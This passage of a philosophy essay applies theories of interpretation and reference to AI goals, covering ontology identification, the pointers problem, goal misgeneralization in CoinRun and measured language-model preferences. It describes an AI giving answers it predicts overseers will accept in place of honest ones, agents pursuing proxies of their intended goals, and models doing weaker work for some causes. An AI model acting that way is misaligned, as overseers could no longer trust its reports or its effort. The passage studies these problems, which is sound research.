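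Natural properties don't help much with the sanctuary, because starving is no less natural a property than thriving, so something else has to rule out the wish that the rabbits starve. Elliott stresses that naturalness was only one of several factors for Lewis, who also put limits on which hypotheses people find credible before they have any evidence and on what they can want for its own sake. He thought a basic craving for a saucer of mud, for instance, would be unintelligible. The swapped interpretation of the keeper violates both limits, since on it she believes, for no reason, that friendly letters come from places that starve rabbits, and is glad of it.

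But some people really are cruel. A donor might look for the sanctuaries with the worst inspection reports and send them money. He may trust the inspectors and want rabbits to starve, or he may want rabbits to thrive and believe that inspectors get everything backwards. By Williams's proof, the two interpretations fit his behavior equally well. Nearly everybody would choose the first, so a cruel desire must count for less against an interpretation than an absurd belief does, at least in this case. Lewis doesn't say how to weigh them, and Elliott grants that Lewis offered little more than a sketch of these principles.

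Lewis does say how a person can come to have an odd intention. His example is Saul Kripke's "quaddition", which matches addition for small numbers but gives the answer 5 for large ones. Somebody who does ordinary sums intends to add, because that is the default interpretation. To intend to quadd, she would have to say or think something that fits badly with the intention to add. But nothing the cruel donor does could fit badly with the kinder interpretation, provided we also adjust the beliefs we attribute to him. So the default has to apply to combinations of beliefs and desires, not to individual desires.

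Elliott compares the extra principles to the choice of a unit and a zero point for temperature. Facts about how hot things are relative to one another don't settle which numbers to use, but once we fix two of the numbers, the rest follow. The comparison explains why an interpreter needs something besides fit, but it may make the choice between interpretations look too much like a convention. Celsius and Fahrenheit agree about which of two days was hotter, whereas the two interpretations of the keeper disagree about which of two outcomes she prefers.

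Williams developed Lewis's answer in a 2020 book that distinguishes structural rationality (coherence) from substantive rationality (responding to reasons). On his account, the correct interpretation is the one that makes the agent most rational in both ways. Pautz's review of the book, *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, illustrates the idea with Sally, a prehistoric woman who dodges a rock. A perverse interpreter could say that she wants the rock to hit her, thinks it is flying away, and believes that moving aside will magically bring it back. These attitudes would be coherent, but Sally has reasons to believe that the rock is coming towards her and to want to avoid pain.

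The perverse interpretation of Sally isn't one of Lewis's swaps. Being hit by a rock feels different from being missed, so the two outcomes belong to different cells. To maintain this interpretation through a lifetime of dodging rocks, the interpreter would have to suppose that she never learns from being missed. That is a good reason to reject it, even if we have no view about which desires are reasonable. The sanctuary is a harder case, since the keeper never finds out.

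Pautz (2021) asks what makes one basic desire more reasonable than another, and notes that Williams says less about this than about reasons for belief. Pautz suggests that conscious experience supplies some of the reasons. For example, anyone in terrible pain has a reason to want it to stop. That would explain why Sally wants to avoid the rock, but not why the keeper should want distant rabbits to be fed. The keeper will never feel their hunger, so her reason would have to be a moral one.

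### Thinking past the bubble

In *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, David Chalmers doubts that such reasons help to determine what anyone thinks. He finds it easy to imagine people with no morals, and only a little harder to imagine people who never learn from experience, but much harder to imagine someone who rejects the simplest logical inferences or never takes the means to her ends. He takes this as evidence that logic and means–end reasoning matter far more to having a mind than morality or induction do. If he is right, an amoral keeper is as intelligible as a kind one, and charity gives us no reason to choose between them.

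Chalmers thinks the content of perception alone can solve the bubble puzzle. Suppose the keeper's bubble extends 100 metres and she can see that two things are a metre apart. If her thoughts inherit the concept of a metre from her perception, she can put many metres together and think about something 200 metres away. She can do the same with colours and other things she perceives. Her thoughts then reach well beyond her bubble, and nobody can freely reassign their content. In the same way, a keeper who has seen rabbits starve could form the thought that rabbits she can't see are starving.

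Williams (2021), in *Reply to Critics*, answers that this requires a better theory of perception than anyone has. He borrows Karen Neander's view that a perceptual state represents whatever it has the biological function of responding to. Her view gives content to the whole state, but Chalmers needs content for its parts, such as the part that stands for being a metre apart. Williams describes two different relations that might be the content of that part.

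One rival relation comes from a permutation. It holds between the proxies of two things exactly when the things are a metre apart. Some pair of objects therefore stands in the permuted relation exactly when some pair is a metre apart, so a state that has the function of responding to one relation seems to have the function of responding to the other. The other rival matches being a metre apart inside the bubble but differs from it outside. Since biological functions come from evolution, Williams lets this bubble also include the surroundings of all the agent's ancestors, so that nothing that shaped her perception would have distinguished the two relations.

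The only rival interpretation that threatens the keeper's wishes is the one that changes outside the bubble. A permuted relation does no harm if the interpreter permutes everything else to match. But suppose her concept of starving stood for a property that coincides with starving in every barn she or her ancestors ever saw, and with thriving everywhere else. Then she would be dreading a good life for the sanctuary's rabbits. Lewis's preference for natural properties helps here because this property is gerrymandered, whereas the plain wish that rabbits should starve was not. So perception and naturalness together may settle what she wants, though neither can alone.

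This defence assumes that the keeper's thoughts have parts that recur, as the word "starving" recurs in different sentences, and that these parts are connected to perception. Williams doesn't want to assume that every thinker is built this way, and mentions octopuses, aliens and groups of people as possible exceptions. He sees a choice between making the theory of perception richer and relying on substantive rationality for the rest. Chalmers thinks using both is overkill.

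### Other people in the same state

In *Lewis on Indeterminacy and Meaning Constraints*, Schwarz questions whether there is a radical problem. He points out that Lewis's rival interpretations differ only over fairly remote possibilities, and that Lewis proved his result only for a simplified model. For Lewis, what a state of mind represents also depends on what it does in other actual and possible people who share it. Schwarz thinks the difference between taking grass to be green and taking it to be grue would surely show up in some of these people. He allows that something may remain unsettled, perhaps whether a person means to add or to quadd, but he thinks this is nothing like the indeterminacy Putnam argued for.

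This reply is promising for the sanctuary case. Someone in the keeper's state of mind might work there. If he saw the staff withholding food and tried to stop them, an interpretation on which people in that state want the rabbits to starve would no longer fit his behaviour. In Williams's terms, the worker's evidence and actions divide the worlds into smaller cells than the keeper's do, and the two sanctuary worlds fall into different cells.

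How much this achieves depends on who counts as being in the same state. Considering what the keeper herself would do with different evidence isn't enough, because Lewis's test of fit already includes that and the swapped interpretation passes. The other people have to be able to observe or do things that she can't, and we must be able to say that they share her state without first saying what she wants. Even then, there may be regions of the universe that nobody could ever observe. A person may hope that any creatures living there are happy, and the worker at the sanctuary doesn't help us determine what that hope is about.

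## What an artificial agent's goal is about

An interpreter watches what someone does and tries to work out what she wants. The designers of an artificial agent have the opposite task, because they know what they want the agent to pursue and have to express it in terms of the agent's model of the world.

The diamond maximiser is a thought experiment from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The task is to write a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, using unlimited computing power if necessary. The goal looks easy to define, because the amount of diamond is just the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. Their program's model of the world is a list of atoms, and each entry gives the atom's element (6 means carbon) and the atoms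 it is bonded to. The program's goal is to maximise the number of 6s bonded to exactly four other 6s.

Then experiments reveal protons, neutrons and electrons. If the program switches to a model that lists these particles, the model contains no 6s, and the count of diamonds is zero whatever the program does. If the programmers allowed only models that consist of atoms, the simplest one that fits the experiments may describe a universe containing a gigantic computer, built from atoms, that simulates nuclear physics and sends the results to the program's camera. The program would then try to make diamonds in the universe around that computer, and it's hard to guess what this would lead it to do. Working out what the old goal refers to in the new model is called the ontology identification problem ("ontology" here means the kinds of things a model contains).

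A chemist would say that carbon atoms have turned out to have nuclei with six protons, and would go on counting diamonds. But the old goal doesn't settle every case, such as diamonds made of carbon-14. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, though it has two extra neutrons. The old model had only one kind of carbon, so somebody has to decide whether those diamonds count.

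### Matching two models

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc 2011) gives a general method for carrying an agent's values over from an old model to a new one. Let U be a function that gives a value to each state of the old model. De Blanc looks for a function φ that maps each state of the new model to a state of the old one, so that a new state s gets the value U(φ(s)). φ has to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how anyone has labelled their states. To find it, a computer searches for translations between the models that make each model's predictions about movements and sensor readings match the other's as closely as possible.

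De Blanc's example is an agent in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five locations. In the best match the computer found between the new model and the old one, the new ends correspond to the old ends, the new second location to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. The new middle location corresponds to either of the old inner locations, with a probability of about a half each. The agent's goal is unchanged, since the right end still has the value 1 and everywhere else has 0. If the goal had been to stand one step from the left end, the second location would have had the value 1 and the middle one about 0.5. The old model had no middle location, so the match doesn't determine whether standing there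 would count.

An agent's sensors can settle which object a variable in its model stands for if they distinguish the objects. Structure alone can't distinguish objects that have the same place in the structure. Suppose an agent feeds two rabbits, Moss and Fern, by pulling levers that fill their dishes. Its model has two variables, A and B, and represents lever 1 as feeding A and lever 2 as feeding B. Lever 1 actually feeds Moss. The designers want Moss fed and have found A and B inside the agent, but they don't know which lever feeds which rabbit. The model therefore fits what they know about the hutch equally well whether A stands for Moss and B for Fern or the reverse.

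| | Goal | What the model says about lever 1 | Lever the agent pulls | Who eats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Feed A | It feeds A | 1 | Moss |
| Swap A and B everywhere | Feed B | It feeds B | 1 | Moss |
| Swap A and B in the goal only | Feed B | It feeds A | 2 | Fern |

Swapping the variables everywhere doesn't change the agent's choices, for the same reason that the keeper's choices stayed the same when an interpreter relabelled her wishes and beliefs together. Let φ(w) be the state of the model that corresponds to the world w, so that the agent in effect gives w the value U(φ(w)). If a permutation π renames the states, and we adjust both the goal and the matching, the new value is U(π⁻¹(π(φ(w)))), which is the same number. If we change only the goal, it is U(π⁻¹(φ(w))), which is usually different. Designers risk this mistake whenever they attach a goal to the variable they think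 stands for diamond, or for Moss, and leave the rest of the model as it was. They can discover the mistake by watching which rabbit gets fed.

Real models seem to be much less symmetrical than the one with the levers. In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data* (2025), Schnaus and colleagues tried to match a model of images with a model of words without any captioned pictures. They searched for the permutation that best lines up the similarities among the images with those among the words. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026), this worked up to 100% of the time on a set of ten categories, few enough to try every permutation. A larger-scale version classified 51.1% of images correctly, where guessing would get 10%. So the similarities among cats, dogs and trucks can be uneven enough to show which word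 goes with which kind of picture. But the match is between two models, and it would be exactly as good if we reinterpreted both as being about proxies.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves when a translation between two agents' hidden variables must exist. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about 1,000 rolls of a loaded die but explain them differently. Alice's hidden variable is the die's bias. Once she knows the bias, the first 500 rolls tell her nothing more about the other 500, and she can estimate the bias quite well from either half. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. Whatever variable Bob uses to explain the connection between the two halves must contain all the information they share, and this includes the bias because it can be recovered from either half. The paper also proves that only natural latents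 come with this guarantee.

This is an advance on matching by structure because it gives a reason to expect different minds to end up with some of the same variables. It applies only where natural latents exist, at least approximately, and where both agents make the same predictions. It also fixes Alice's variable only up to a one-to-one recoding. Wentworth and Lorell present the result as an answer to an indeterminacy that Quine made famous, but the Quine paper they cite is about rival theories that make the same predictions. The theorem doesn't address the different question of whether "bias" refers to the bias or to a proxy of it.

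### The pointers problem

Often there is no written goal to translate, because the AI is supposed to learn what a person values. John Wentworth calls the resulting difficulty the pointers problem. People value things like trees and other people's happiness. In their models of the world, these are hidden variables, which they infer from what they see and hear. They care about the variables themselves, not only their estimates of them. Someone whose friend disappeared ten years ago may want him to be living happily somewhere, even though she will never find out.

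Suppose an AI shows a woman pictures from different possible worlds and asks her to rank the worlds. In some of them there is a massacre in a remote country. She gives a low rank to the few worlds whose pictures include mass graves, and doesn't notice the massacre in the others. The AI may conclude that she wants massacres kept out of the news.

To serve a person's values better, an AI has to work with the hidden variables in her model of the world. If it uses her model, it adopts her mistakes, but its own model may lack those variables. For example, she might want the ghosts of her ancestors to be happy, and an accurate model would not include ghosts.

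The value functions in earlier sections gave a number to every complete possible world, but people think in something like the states of de Blanc's models, such as "the tree is healthy", and only a function like φ gives us a value for each world. If a person's values were already defined over complete worlds, an AI that considered only worlds without ghosts possible could ignore the ghosts' happiness, because those worlds wouldn't differ in it. Most people would agree roughly what φ is for trees, but for ghosts there may be no good candidate, or several, such as whether anyone remembers the ancestors kindly. One proposal is that the AI should adopt the reinterpretation that the person would endorse on reflection. That seems right, but then φ depends partly on what she values and can't come from comparing models alone.

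Developers could ask the AI about the hidden variables. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, study an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers can't observe whether the sun was shining, and they want its honest best guess. They reward answers they judge correct, so an agent that gives whatever answer it predicts they will judge correct earns the same reward as an honest one. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training that relies on feedback and depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce the honest agent, even if all the feedback is accurate. They assume that every variable has a unique name and that asking a question means giving the agent one of those names, so the difficulty remains even when nobody doubts what "sunshine" refers to.

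### Coins that no longer mark the end

There are three kinds of doubt about what an artificial agent's goal is about. A test can settle the first kind. The second is only about how to divide up the same stuff, and the third is about parts of the world that no evidence bears on. Only the second and third resemble the problems that Quine and Lewis raised.

The best-known testable case of doubt about an agent's goal comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles towards a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Di Langosco and colleagues trained agents by rewarding them for getting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. During training, an agent whose goal was the coin would have behaved the same way as one whose goal was the end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agents generally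 ignored it and ran to the end.

Counting coins can be misleading in such a test. An agent trained the usual way in *CoinRun* (2023) still collected the coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.5%, and the trained agent ran past coins that weren't in its way. The test also needs to check that a failing agent is pursuing something else and isn't just incompetent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this by also scoring agents on the goal they are suspected of having. In a game where keys open chests, for example, no more than three chests are within reach, so an agent that carries more than three keys is probably overvaluing keys.

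More varied training can remove the ambiguity in advance. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of a level later found coins placed anywhere in the level.

An agent that has learned to go to red crosses might value crosses or red things. To study this kind of ambiguity, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. They then put each agent in new mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs in all, and recorded which object it reached first. They gave each object a single score, and the scores correctly predicted which object agents reached first more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Agents trained on one object and then on another often still valued features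 of the first.

Suppose further tests convince everybody that an agent in CoinRun is pursuing the coin. Someone could still say that it wants to touch a brief stage of the coin or an undetached coin part, or that it wants the proxy of the coin to undergo the proxy of being touched. All of these happen in exactly the levels where the agent touches the coin, so no arrangement of levels can distinguish these goals, and the designers don't need to distinguish them. They do need to be careful about what the agent counts if its goal is to have many coins. An agent that counts each coin once will choose differently from one that counts each coin for every second it exists, just as people who counted rabbits chose differently from people who counted rabbit years.

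### Where no evidence reaches

We can describe the diamond maximiser that can only consider universes of atoms in two ways. It may give no credence to worlds whose atoms have parts, or it may think such worlds quite likely but value them all equally, so that nothing it might achieve in them matters to it. Its behaviour can't settle which description is right, because it makes the same choices either way, provided its actions don't affect which kind of world it is in.

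Lewis's swapped interpretations, on which the keeper wanted distant rabbits to starve, also apply to artificial agents. Suppose a diamond maximiser sends out probes that convert distant asteroids into diamond and never report back. It may want the asteroids to become diamond and believe that the probes work, or want them to stay rock and believe that the probes fail. The difference doesn't matter to someone who cares only about what happens to the asteroids, because the agent launches the same probes either way, with the same effect.

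Which values we attribute to an agent matters a great deal if someone copies them without its beliefs, as the AI in the pointers problem is supposed to do with a person's values. Suppose an AI attributed the swapped values to the keeper in the sanctuary example, −10 if the rabbits thrive and 10 if they starve, but used its own well-founded belief that the sanctuary is 80% likely to be kind. It would value donating at 0.8 × −10 + 0.2 × 10 = −6. Keeping the money was worth 4 to her, so the AI would keep it and, given the chance, look for a crueller sanctuary. The swapped values did no harm while they were paired with the swapped beliefs. An AI that learns values from behaviour therefore needs the extra principles Lewis asked for, even if an observer who only wants to predict the keeper does not.

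### Wolves and snow

AI researchers sometimes cite Quine when discussing failures that a test would expose. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, discusses an image classifier that learned to label photographs "wolf" when they showed snow, because all the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. Demichelis says the classifier, like Quine's linguist, faces the inscrutability of reference. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, use the same classifier as an example of an AI that learned a different concept from ours, and appeal to the gavagai argument to explain why sharing words isn't enough.

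Anyone can find out what the classifier responds to by showing it a wolf on grass and an empty snowfield. Demichelis accepts that it would keep its mistaken association only because it lacked further evidence. Quine's linguist would have ruled out such associations early on by asking "Gavagai?" about white things that weren't rabbits and rabbits that weren't white. The inscrutability of reference concerns what remains open after all such tests. Even if the classifier had learned from varied photographs and labelled wolves perfectly, Quine would still ask whether its label applied to wolves, to stages of wolves or to undetached wolf parts.

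Rane and colleagues are right that people and machines can use the same words but sort the world differently, and that this matters for safety. They suggest giving AI systems more sensory experience and more interaction with people. This is a sensible remedy for mistakes like the one about snow, but it wouldn't help distinguish wolves from wolf stages, because the two look exactly alike.

### Reading the network

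Lewis's test of fit considers only an agent's evidence and behaviour, but engineers can also look inside an artificial agent. This clearly helps when a doubt about the agent's goal can be tested. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose whole policy is a readable decision tree. It was trained with the goal always in the top right corner and the lava always in the same place. The tree showed that the agent had learned a route for that layout, not a general way of reaching the goal. When the researchers then moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck.

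For a large neural network, researchers have to infer what the internal activity represents. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) does this for an agent that navigates an environment, by extracting its representations of its surroundings and its plan. Researchers can then judge the agent's actions by what it believes about its surroundings rather than by what is actually there. If the agent walks away from the goal, it may not want to get there, or it may be mistaken about where the goal is, and we might not be able to tell which from its behaviour alone.

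Internal evidence is much less helpful in choosing between an object and its proxy. Suppose researchers find a group of numbers in the network that always gives the position of the coin. Since each coin has exactly one proxy, the same numbers also give the position of the proxy's coin, so the researchers could just as well describe them as information about the proxy. They call it the coin's position because that is how they labelled their examples. To justify saying that the numbers represent the coin and not the proxy, they need a theory of representation, perhaps one based on causes or natural properties. Looking inside the network can supply the facts needed to apply such a theory, such as the causal route from the coin to the numbers, but it can't show that the theory is right.

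Internal evidence could be more useful where behaviour provides no evidence. Chalmers's answer to the bubble puzzle assumed that thoughts have recurring parts, and researchers can check whether this is true of a network. The same internal feature might be active when the network processes a starving rabbit in front of its camera and when it plans for rabbits it will never see. If the feature lowers the value of the plan in both cases, that counts strongly against saying that the agent wants the distant rabbits to starve. An interpreter could insist that the feature changes its meaning outside the agent's evidence, but would then have to explain why one mechanism has two opposite meanings.

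The theorem of Friedl and colleagues covers only training that depends on behaviour, so it doesn't rule out using internal evidence. It also doesn't show that training with access to the agent's internal workings would succeed.

### Whether a language model's words refer

Some critics doubt that language models' words refer to anything, since the models learn from text and have never seen or touched an apple. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, answer with an example. Luke, a student, knows of the mathematician Peano only from a short article that wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats this, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. His word refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano, whereas ants that happened to trace the same sentence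 in the sand would not refer to anybody.

A language model that has read the same article resembles Luke in that its text also has a history. Mandelkern and Linzen think the right question is whether the model belongs to the community in the relevant sense. They don't claim to have shown that it does, but they think its lack of experience with apples doesn't settle the question.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports two other replies to the critics. Piantadosi and Hill hold that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, which a model can learn from text. Pavlick thinks the question is empirical and that we should study the models' internal representations. Ramidi and Scharp suggest that a model's words get their meaning because patterns in how words occur together are caused by patterns in how things occur together. They don't think word patterns always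 mirror reality, since "dragon" has much the same neighbours in English and Portuguese although there are no dragons.

None of these proposals distinguishes rabbits from rabbit stages. Relations between concepts stay the same if we relabel everything together, and patterns of co-occurrence don't help because rabbits and their stages always occur together. On Mandelkern and Linzen's view, a model that belongs to our community inherits whatever reference our words have, along with any inscrutability. They add that a model trained on the text of many communities might have quite indeterminate reference, but that the same is plausibly true of people on a smaller scale.

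On their view, if the wolf classifier's label counts as the English word "wolf", it refers to wolves, and applying it to a husky in the snow produces a false statement about wolves. Likewise, someone who calls an elm a beech is wrong about the tree and hasn't given "beech" a new meaning. Yet the classifier responds to snow. So knowing what every word in a system's output refers to isn't enough to know what guides its behaviour. A language model could write, sincerely in some sense, that it wants rabbits to thrive, with every word referring to the right thing, and still act on something else.

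### What measured preferences fix

Researchers have begun to measure what language models prefer by having them choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitting a value to each outcome. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) did this with seven models, using outcomes that included policies and numbers of lives saved among various nationalities, religions and animal species. The fitted values predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit, so each model's choices are close to what a single ranking would produce.

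Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports, and to translate from Chinese. They told each model that if its work was the best in a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was sometimes one the model ranked high and sometimes one it ranked low. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. The models could do better work, since what they wrote after an explicit plea for effort won 76.8% of comparisons with what they wrote under the ordinary instructions. What the prize would fund also had some effect, since work for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with work that had no cause attached.

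The models might still have the preferences they report, because whether an incentive works depends on beliefs as well as values. A model that didn't believe the competition was real would have no reason to try harder, however much it cared about the outcome. The result with harmful causes makes this explanation less plausible but doesn't rule it out, since a model might have learned to do worse work whenever a harmful purpose appears in its instructions. Zhou and Ackerman conclude only that coherent choices between outcomes aren't evidence that the outcomes motivate a model elsewhere.

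*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) quotes Goldstein and Lederman's version of interpretationism, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. By that standard, the ranking Zhou and Ackerman measured does well at predicting choices but badly at predicting essays. The standard also needs to be stricter, because if being rational just means having coherent attitudes, the ordinary and swapped interpretations of the keeper predict her actions equally well, and she would count as wanting the same rabbits both to thrive and to starve.

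The model may not even have a single ranking that holds across contexts. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compares more than 1.2 million choices by five models in five deployment contexts, and finds that the context changes preferences far more than rewording or reordering the options. We could still fit a single value function by letting outcomes have different values in different contexts, as we did for the keeper who refused to swap Moss for a duplicate. But a value function that can vary with every context doesn't predict much in a new one.

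These experiments directly measure a ranking of descriptions. When a model chooses "100 rabbits live" over "100 hares live", no animals live or die as a result. To infer a ranking of worlds, we have to read the descriptions as English and assume that the model's choices depend on what the descriptions mean. That assumption is reasonable for systems that use English so well, but the wolf classifier is a reminder that it can be wrong. Brown and Young's maze agents needed no such assumption, because they went to the cross or the ring itself instead of choosing between descriptions. An equally direct test for a language model would give it control over a real event, such as which of two animals gets fed, and then change the wording, the context and the animals separately to see which of them its choices follow.
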